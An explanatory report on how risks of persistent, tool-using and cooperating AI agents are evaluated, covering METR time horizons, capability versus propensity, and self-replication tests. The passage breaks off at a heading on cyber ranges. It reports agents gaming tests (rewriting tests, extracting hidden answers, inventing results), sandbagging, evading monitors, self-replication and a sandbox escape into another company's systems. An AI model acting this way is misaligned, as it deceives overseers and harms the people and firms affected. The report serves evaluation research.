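# How the Risks of Long-Running, Tool-Using and Cooperating AI Agents Are Evaluated

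## What changes when an AI system can persist, use tools and work with others

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan, act through other programs and react to the results. A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, the model answers a person's question and the person decides what to do with the answer. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now also offer their models as agents, which can work on a task for hours or days and may exchange messages with other agents.

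Evaluating such a system means systematically assessing what it can do and how it may fail. Developers evaluate their own agents before release, independent organisations and government institutes evaluate some of them again, and regulators ask to see results. Many of the methods were developed when the systems being tested only answered questions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that traditional methods have not reliably shown how autonomous agents behave.

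### One repair job

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix its billing program, which gets the total wrong on invoices dated the last day of a month. The model receives the request and a list of tools. It produces a line of text containing a command to open a file. Software around the model recognises the command, opens the file and adds the contents to the model's next input. The model then produces an edit, and then a command to run the program's tests. Two tests fail, and the software adds the error messages to the model's input. After an hour the model saves a note that the fault lies in the rounding code and that the tax table is correct. The next morning a fresh session starts by reading the note. The agent also asks a second agent to check leap-year dates, and sends it a message about what it has found so far.

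Each of those commands is a tool call, an action an agent takes through outside software, such as running code, sending an email or querying a database. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, memory, instructions and budget. The same model may behave quite differently in a different scaffold, which makes evaluation difficult.

Consider the note first. If it is wrong, and the tax table is the real culprit, the next session starts from the mistake and so does every session after it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which models made more mistakes once their own earlier output contained mistakes. Even without that effect the arithmetic is unkind. An agent that gets each step right 99 times in 100, and never repairs an error, completes 100 steps cleanly only about 37%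 of the time. (Real agents do repair some errors, which is what the failing tests are for, so the figure is only an illustration.)

An agent's goals can drift in the same way. Suppose the note ends with "remaining task: get the two tests to pass". That is nearly what the company wanted, but an agent working from the note can achieve it by rewriting the tests. A persistent agent is one that pursues a task over a long run, or over many sessions with stored memory. Evaluators measure its capability as a time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

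Tools let an AI system act directly on files, programs and accounts. A chatbot that proposes a bad edit to a billing program has only produced text, but an agent can make the edit itself, and wrong invoices may go out before anyone looks. An agent can also cause harm through steps that all appear harmless individually. Opening a file, copying it and sending a message are ordinary office tasks, but together they may amount to a theft of customer data.

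Tools also seem to weaken a model's refusals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young plausibly suggest that this is because most safety training compares short text answers given to short text prompts, which are very different from a long series of tool calls.

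The second agent adds multi-agent coordination: two or more agents divide work, share information or adjust to one another, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the second agent discovers that the test program accepts any file with the right name, even an empty one. A lone agent without memory would lose that discovery when its run ended, but agents with a message channel can spread it to a hundred others within minutes. They can spread the mistaken note about the tax table just as fast.

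Industry practice was slow to account for this. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its April 2025 report on members' practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, acknowledges that one common type of assessment typically examines models one at a time. It can therefore miss what two models with complementary strengths could do together.

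### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a system can do when evaluators try to get its best performance. Propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. Safeguards are measures meant to keep a behaviour from causing harm, such as trained refusals, filters, file permissions, monitoring software, or a person who must approve each change.

For the billing agent, these require separate experiments. To find out whether it *can* doctor the tests so that they pass, an evaluator tells it to and counts how often it succeeds. Because the agent was following an instruction, the count doesn't show what it does unprompted. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example in its textbook of a system that can write malicious code when told to but never does otherwise.

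To learn whether the agent *would* doctor the tests, the evaluator gives it a fault that is very hard to fix and leaves the test files open to editing. If the agent leaves the tests alone, it may have held back, lacked the skill, or never considered the option. An attempt to doctor them is also limited evidence, because an agent can attempt something it is unable to carry out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2026) put models under pressure and gave them simulated dangerous tools. The models frequently chose the high-risk tools even though they could not have carried out such actions unaided. The study also found that general capability was largely unrelated to the propensity for unsafe choices, so ranking models by capability is a poor guide to how they rank on propensity. Real tools in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) would make a stronger test than simulated ones.

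A safeguard experiment tests the protections around an agent rather than the agent itself. For example, the evaluator locks the test files and has someone try to get round the lock. Even if the lock holds a hundred times, the agent may be both able and inclined to cheat, and the next customer may install it without a lock. This is a reason to test the same model more than once. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes developers testing a model before adding any safety measures to find its maximum capability, after adding safeguards to see how much they reduce it, and again as close to release as possible.

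Risk depends on all of these together. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a skilled communicator who is less likely to succeed at persuasion because they have little tendency to manipulate. It also found that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways. Yet evaluation has concentrated on capability, and the tools for measuring propensity are new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers test items on which a system can show too little or too much of a trait, and presents them as support for future research.

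Propensity is also harder to measure because it changes with circumstances. A company that runs every agent in its system can test each one against accurate simulations of the others. When some of the agents belong to someone else, the company has to guess how they will behave or arrange joint tests, and in an open environment old results become outdated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the less a deployer knows about operating conditions, the more its evaluation must rely on capability.

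### Kinds of evidence

How would someone outside the company find out whether the billing agent doctors its tests?

Written questions to a developer or its staff can reveal facts that no experiment on the model can, such as which version the testers examined, who had authority to stop the release, and whether anything went wrong inside the company. But an answer contains only what the company knows and is willing to put in writing, so even a truthful one may contain very little. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

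Fixed question sets take little effort to run, and anyone can repeat them on the next model. They measure factual knowledge reasonably well until the questions leak into training data or every model scores near the top. They are much weaker evidence of how a model will act, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain why by comparing two inputs. In the first, a model reads a paragraph stating that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it has the means to copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. In the second, an agent finds the news of its replacement in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. No one asks it a question, and its means of copying itself is a file browser. The agent has to infer the situation, come up with its own actions and deal with their results over many steps. Its scaffold also adds memory and planning that the bare model lacked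 when it answered the question.

The empirical support for their argument is mixed in quality, and they call it preliminary. Some of it shows only that scaffolds raise ability, which nobody disputes. They also cite more relevant work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied standard safety training to a misaligned model and found that it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. That result is enough to show that good answers shouldn't count as reassurance. A bad answer might still be a useful warning that takes little effort to get.

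A structured evaluation has the agent carry out a fixed set of tasks, which are run and scored in the same way for every model. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) shows how such a test can measure an agent's propensity to break rules. The environment clearly marks an official way to do the job, and matched versions of a task change one thing at a time, such as whether the official way is blocked or how much is at stake. If rule-breaking rises only when the official way is blocked, that is evidence about its cause.

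These tests are artificial. In cybersecurity, Frontier Model Forum notes in its 2026 report that "capture the flag" exercises tell the agent exactly what to look for. Solutions to some of them are also public. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for multi-step attacks, are more realistic but may contain no defenders. Developers also build different scaffolds for these tests, so their scores are hard to compare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

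In red-teaming, people or software act as adversaries and search for inputs or situations that make the system fail, rather than working through a fixed list of tasks. A good red team finds failures that no one thought to write a task for, and a single success shows that the failure is possible. Red-teaming does not measure how often the failure occurs, and a search that finds nothing may reflect the searchers' limited skill or time.

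Controlled trials with people measure only how much the system helps them. Researchers assign participants at random to work with the model or with ordinary resources such as a search engine, then compare results. This isolates the model's contribution better than the other methods discussed here. But trials are slow and expensive, and researchers give participants a clear goal and equipment that a real attacker would have to obtain alone. Help to a person is also the wrong thing to measure for an agent that needs no human partner.

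Last, they could wait until something goes wrong and investigate. Investigators don't have to argue that a real incident is realistic, and a transcript, the full record of a run with its messages and tool calls, can reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. But the harm has already happened, the logs may be partial, and no one can say how many similar runs passed without trouble. Many incidents also never reach an investigator. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for activities such as reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

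### Industry practice in 2025, and since

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes how developers combine these kinds of evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough. The method that takes the least work is a relative assessment. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already judged acceptable, the developer applies the same judgement to the new model, usually within days.

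If the model scores higher, developers run a bottleneck assessment to test whether it supplies a skill that experts think attackers lack, such as laboratory technique for someone trying to make biological weapons. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If no bottleneck seems to remain, they run a threat simulation that covers a large part of the attack, in which novices work with and without the model or the model acts alone. Developers may run these evaluations in parallel, and the boundary between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations is blurry.

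Each route has weaknesses. Benchmark scores are only indirectly linked to real harm, and experts may name the wrong bottleneck. Even the simulations use proxies, because nobody can lawfully rehearse the real attack. Frontier Model Forum also excluded several topics from the report, including how well safeguards work, whether a model's behavior is aligned with human intentions, and what happens after release.

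By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's members had converged on two capability thresholds in their rules for cyber risk. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. One threshold is significant help to non-experts. The other, which directly concerns agents, is an AI system carrying out a cyber attack from start to finish without human intervention. The Forum's cyber report also advises against basing a decision on any single evaluation, though it says nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The Forum's *Publications* page lists an August 2025 report on third-party assessments and a June 2026 brief on security practices for agents.

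Of the Forum's 2025 claims, the one that has held up worst is that autonomous sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, "does not yet appear to be a significant risk". The finding by Bengio and colleagues makes that claim less reassuring, because recognising a test is most of what a model would need in order to sandbag. It does not directly refute the claim, since a model can recognise a test and still try to do well on it.

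### Elicitation, and why a failed test proves little

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to bring out a model's full capability through prompts, tools and budget. The billing agent might fail every repair if its scaffold did not let it run the tests, but succeed at most of them if it did. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect examples from older models. On the number puzzle Game of 24, one simple scaffold raised success from about 7% to as much as 74%. On a set of machine-learning contests, another scaffold raised the share of o1-preview's entries that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. Newer models may gain more or less from such help. A score measures the model together with its scaffold, and many researchers treat it only as a lower bound on the model's capability.

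Success at a task shows that an agent has the ability, but an agent can fail for reasons other than lacking the ability: the prompt was poor, a tool broke, the budget ran out, or the model refused or sandbagged. A failure is therefore more reassuring when the elicitation was better. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be able or unable to do a task. If the test would reveal the ability 60% of the time when it exists, a failure lowers the probability that the agent has it from 50% to only about 29%. If better elicitation raised that detection rate to 95%, the same failure would lower the probability to about 5%.

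Chance matters too, particularly for agents that can try again. An agent that succeeds in one run out of twenty on average will fail all of twenty independent runs about 36% of the time, and an evaluator might then record a success rate of zero. Someone who can launch a hundred runs has a better than 99% chance of at least one success.

Developers have practical ways to address this. The Frontier Model Forum describes versions of a model that refuse fewer requests and are kept only for assessment, because attackers can often remove refusals through jailbreaks or further training. It advises leaving a margin for better techniques and treating results as valid for a limited time, since a model that fails a task with today's tools may pass with next year's. No evaluator can try every scaffold, so how much effort to make is a matter of judgement. The Forum's standard is the effort that a relevant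 adversary would realistically make. That standard fits misuse well enough, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent that acts without an adversary behind it.

### What evaluators look for

The 2025 report lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyber attacks, and autonomous AI research. It adds that some developers also test for deception. Five capabilities matter most for persistent, tool-using and cooperating agents.

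Autonomous cyber attack means finding a way into a network, moving through it and reaching a goal without human direction. Automation of AI research means doing the work that developers do to build better models. Evaluators test for it with engineering tasks and compare the results with those of human experts. It matters partly because success could speed up everything else on the list. Self-replication means that an agent copies itself to other machines and keeps running there, which would prevent people from switching it off.

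Bengio and colleagues use "deception" to mean systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. Deception is a special concern because it can make the evidence about other risks unreliable. It also affects when models need to be tested. Misuse by people with few resources generally becomes a serious concern only when a model is widely available, so testing for it can wait until near release, but the Forum warned in 2025 that autonomous and deceptive capabilities can cause harm before then. OpenAI's models later did so in the Hugging Face incident. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* reports that they escaped a sandbox during a test of their cyber skills and broke into another company's systems.

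Unsanctioned cooperation means agents pool work or information in ways nobody authorised. It is broader than collusion, which implies secrecy and usually a victim. For example, two billing agents can share the trick with the empty file without hiding anything. Each agent might never have found the trick when tested alone.

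## Measuring how long agents can work and sustain themselves

The best-known measure of how well agents persist at a task is the time horizon used by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models. It rates tasks as different as a bug fix and a machine-learning experiment by how long a skilled person would need to do them. These hours measure difficulty, so an agent with a twelve-hour time horizon does not necessarily work for twelve hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's public tracker, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

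Each run is also a single attempt, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. A long horizon is therefore only indirect evidence of how well an agent works when it resumes from its own notes the next morning, like the one repairing the billing program.

### From human working time to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite part of a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor, with the goal of making it thirty times faster. Every task comes with code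 that scores the result automatically.

METR first times people on the tasks. For the longer tasks, it uses contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience, who work in the same computing environment as the agents and earn bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, a kind of average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. When METR has no successful attempt, researchers estimate the length, as they did for 21 tasks in the original suite.

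Next, the agent attempts each task several times, eight in the original study and six in METR's current practice. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand by trying the model on a separate set of practice tasks. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and METR then fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratios between task lengths matter, so going from 10 minutes to 20 lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 hours to 10. The fitting program finds the h and b that best match the observed successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a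 dozen variants of one puzzle don't decide the result.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, illustrate the formula. On the original suite, the model's time horizon was 289 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so b times log2(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Since log2(289/27) is 3.42, b is about 0.41. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, log2(289/480) is −0.73, so the formula predicts success about 43% of the time.

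The predicted success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the horizon. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the curve still predicts 26% success on a thirty-hour task.

Success rates also fall more gradually as tasks get longer than they would if an agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of task length, much like the agent in the earlier example that got each step right 99 times in 100. With a constant chance of failure, success would have a half-life, an idea that *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* examines, and the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times as long. For Opus 4.5, it was nearly eleven times as long.

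Part of the explanation is probably that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's chance of success on a particular task as long as its 50% horizon can therefore be far from 50%.

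Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. It doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in this trend than in the figure for any one model, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

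### A larger suite, a corrected model and a ceiling

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models themselves had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which seems right, so the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

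In March METR (2026) explained that its fitting program had penalized steep curves, which made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve reaches the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

In the same post, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The real model occasionally fails at very easy tasks, and these failures flatten the fitted curve, so a few failures on five-minute tasks can add hours to the estimated horizon. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

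METR's own confidence intervals are wider than any of these adjustments. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally, but she still revised her expectations. In January she had forecast that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she thought this was much too conservative.

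The main problem is a shortage of hard tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models succeed at most of its tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its result for that model is "at least 16 hours", which does not show whether the model is slightly or vastly better than Opus 4.6.

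In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the original paper's authors explained that the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are costly to make. Timing people on them costs even more. A single attempt at a week-long task takes a week of a professional's time, and the attempt may fail.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents evidence from public models that bears on the automation of AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks with estimated human times far beyond those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*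 (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The longer tasks raise the upper limit of what the suite can measure, but their lengths are estimates, so they do little to solve the problem of untimed tasks.

### When the agent cheats

The billing agent could make its tests pass by rewriting them. Should a test of its ability count that as a success?

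When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one case, the model's intermediate submission included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same simple scaffold.

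| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each way of scoring runs in which the agent cheated measures something different. Counting them as failures measures the length of task the agent completes within the rules, which understates its ability if it could have done the work honestly but took a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives the agent credit for breaking the test, which is a real skill and in some settings a dangerous one, but shows little about its software engineering ability. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

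METR still had to assess the risk, and it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible use of the available evidence, but the time horizon contributed little to the conclusion. The evaluation was also less independent than the word "external" may suggest, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

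METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because the model misbehaved openly, OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI told METR about them. METR takes this as a sign that OpenAI would also detect something worse. But METR acknowledges that if the next model misbehaves much less, it may have become either more honest or better at hiding its misbehavior. Evaluators can't distinguish between these explanations by running the model in a test environment, and METR thinks they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

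METR looks for cheating by searching transcripts with language models and keywords, and staff also look through runs by hand. Several people then review whatever has been flagged. Any cheating they miss goes into the data as a legitimate success.

How often an agent cheats also depends on its scaffold. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asked agents to improve on the reported results of 48 published machine-learning projects. With a scaffold adapted from one of METR's, agents gamed the scoring in up to 47.9% of runs, for example by reporting invented numbers. The team's checks found no gaming when agents used its own scaffold, which searches many possible solutions and revises failed ones. This may be because an agent with a better way to make progress has less use for a shortcut. The models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old, and the team did not measure how often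 its checks miss gaming or flag honest work.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, released CheatBench in October 2026 to directly measure agents' tendency to cheat. Its researchers had noticed the problem in an earlier test of freelance work, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 78% for xAI's Grok, 75% each for DeepSeek and Google's Gemini, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The shortcuts include finding a hidden answer key and copying a competitor's work.

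These percentages apply to the situations in the benchmark, and an office job may offer more or fewer chances to cheat. The ranking is probably more informative than the levels, since the choice of tasks alone can't easily explain a gap as large as that between 11% and 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, told IT Brew that simple rules such as "Don't look up answers online" sometimes work well against cheating. METR also believes that the wording of a task affects how often a model cheats. But Mazeika warned that training may teach models to evade monitors, so a low score could mean either that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better.

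### Clean tasks and messy work

Even when an agent completes METR's tasks without cheating, its success may be weak evidence of how well it would do ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues list several ways the tasks differ from such work: code scores every task, the agent deals with no other agents, single mistakes rarely ruin the result, resources are seldom scarce, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent acts on it. The team rated its longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

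In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR should have given most prominence to its results on the messier half of the tasks, which are the closest to real software work. No model in the original data succeeded on more than 30% of them. METR's main reply is that performance on these tasks improved at a similar rate to performance on the rest. Both points are correct, but Witkin's is about what an agent can do today, while METR's is about how quickly that is changing. Even the messy tasks had to be clean enough for a program to score.

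METR has since published more evidence that supports the critics. It reports on its tracker that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, writes in a list of limitations that METR (2026) published in January that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

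The November update tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily on problems a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and have much less to train on when success is slow to confirm or hard to define. Until this update, almost all of METR's tasks were checkable in this way, so the measure concentrated on the area where models were improving fastest.

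Naam makes a similar case from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that figures on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show far shorter horizons on real research tasks than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that holds up, it counts against METR's reply as well as its headline figure, because the rate of improvement differs too. But company data have their own selection problem, because staff who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. Measured success would then rise slowly even if ability rose fast.

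### How much reliability is enough?

Witkin stresses the difference between the 50% and 80% charts, and Kwa agrees that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate tasks of that length. No company would give its invoices to an agent that gets half of them wrong, and some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more.

METR can't simply report a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be calculated as zero. The 80% figures are also less reliable than they look, because they come from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figures. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall.

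For dangerous capabilities, however, a 50% success threshold may be too strict, because an attacker can keep trying as long as failed attempts use few resources and don't expose the attack. The useful measure would then be the length of task an agent completes at least once in, say, ten attempts. In METR's GPT-5 example, repeated attempts should help on the third of tasks where results were mixed, but much less on the third where the agent failed every time.

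### Whose working time?

METR's whole scale depends on how long humans take to complete the tasks, and Witkin criticizes these times most strongly. He estimates that METR had about three successful human attempts per task. METR recruited the contractors largely through its employees' professional networks. They earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, so a slow worker could earn more than a fast one who didn't win the speed bonus.

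Kwa and colleagues have evidence that the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. They gave five real issues from one of METR's own software projects to both contractors and the people who maintained the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. METR replies that its times describe a capable person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, and acknowledges on the tracker that they probably overestimate how long an expert would need. That definition is fair, but people who repeat the headline figure seldom include it.

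Other biases work in the opposite direction. METR leaves out failed attempts, and people who fail have often met the hardest version of the problem, so the recorded lengths may be too short. Kwa and colleagues also think the pay scheme encouraged some contractors to guess or give up early and move on to another task. When they applied their method to the contractors, the humans' 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR had been willing to pay them for eight hours. They consider that figure artificially low, but it still shows how much a time horizon depends on the test-taker's incentives.

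Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. METR partly addresses this in its March post, estimating that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Errors for the longest tasks are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

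To address another of his complaints, that models may have seen solutions during training, METR reran its analysis without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the rerun left out a handful of machine-learning tasks on which it had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

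If every human time were ten times too long, the trend would keep its slope, but each horizon would arrive later. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so the delay would be 23 months at one doubling every seven months, or 13 months at one every four. That is a modest correction to a forecast of the next decade. Witkin's better argument is that the error may be larger for longer tasks. A specialist might do a "ten-hour" task in two hours but couldn't do a ten-second task in two seconds, and in that case the true growth is slower than the chart shows. Kwa reports a related worry from METR's Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 because most long tasks have no measured human times. METR has no strong reply yet, because 26 of the 31 longest tasks are untimed.

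The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for machines. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4, whose horizon was under four minutes.

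The long-run trend looks much more reliable than any single horizon estimate, but decisions about a particular model depend on that model's own horizon. In evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, as part of its case that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or of "rogue replication". An error of a factor of two was tolerable in that case, but it is less tolerable for a model whose horizon is near the limit of what the task suite can measure.

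### Self-replication in parts

Self-replication is a more literal form of persistence, and METR's horizon gives only indirect evidence of whether an agent can do it. RepliBench, a set of tests that UK AISI published in 2025, splits self-replication into four parts. The agent must obtain money and computing power, copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), get the copy running on a new machine, and keep it running there.

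Testers set separate tasks for each part, in controlled conditions. This is safer and more informative than asking an agent to attempt the whole process. A full test couldn't distinguish an agent that could do nothing from one that lacked a single skill, because both would fail. In the original study, models from early 2025 could rent servers from cloud companies and get model weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

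The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the best models went from almost never completing software tasks that take a person an hour to completing them more than 40% of the time. The Institute also found that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete grew steeply. These general gains probably explain most of the rise in replication scores, since self-replication involves ordinary technical work such as renting a server or installing software.

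An agent that averages 60% across the stages of replication may have a much lower chance of completing them all. If it had a 60% chance at each of four required stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The average can also hide a stage that the agent always fails. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at three stages and never at the fourth also averages 60%, but it has no chance of replicating. Retries could raise the chance of replicating, but they help little if a bank refuses to open an account.

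The tests, which the Institute describes as simplified versions of self-replication tasks, also leave out many of the obstacles an agent would face in the real world. A cloud company can suspend an account that behaves strangely, and a developer guards the weights of its best model far more carefully than a simple exercise does. Some of these obstacles don't always apply, however. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal the weights, because anyone can download them, and a human accomplice could pass the identity check for it.

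The scores also do not measure whether an agent would try to replicate. In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the Institute found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting to replicate.

The last part, keeping a copy running, most resembles persistence. Running for an afternoon achieves little, but to last for months a copy has to pay its bills, repair its own software and move when somebody shuts it down, with no user to ask for help. High scores on separate components and a sixteen-hour horizon on software tasks don't directly show that an agent can do this.

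## Simulated network attacks, and a test that reached real people

An attack on a computer network is a long task with many steps. The attacker finds out which machines exist, takes control of one, uses what is on it to reach the next, and continues until they obtain the data or control the equipment they want. Every step requires tools, and most depend on something found in an earlier step. A simulated attack therefore tests an agent's persistence and tool use together. It also measures a dangerous skill directly, unlike a time horizon for software tasks.

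The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, and an agent might have all the skills without being able to combine them over dozens of steps.

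### What a cyber range contains

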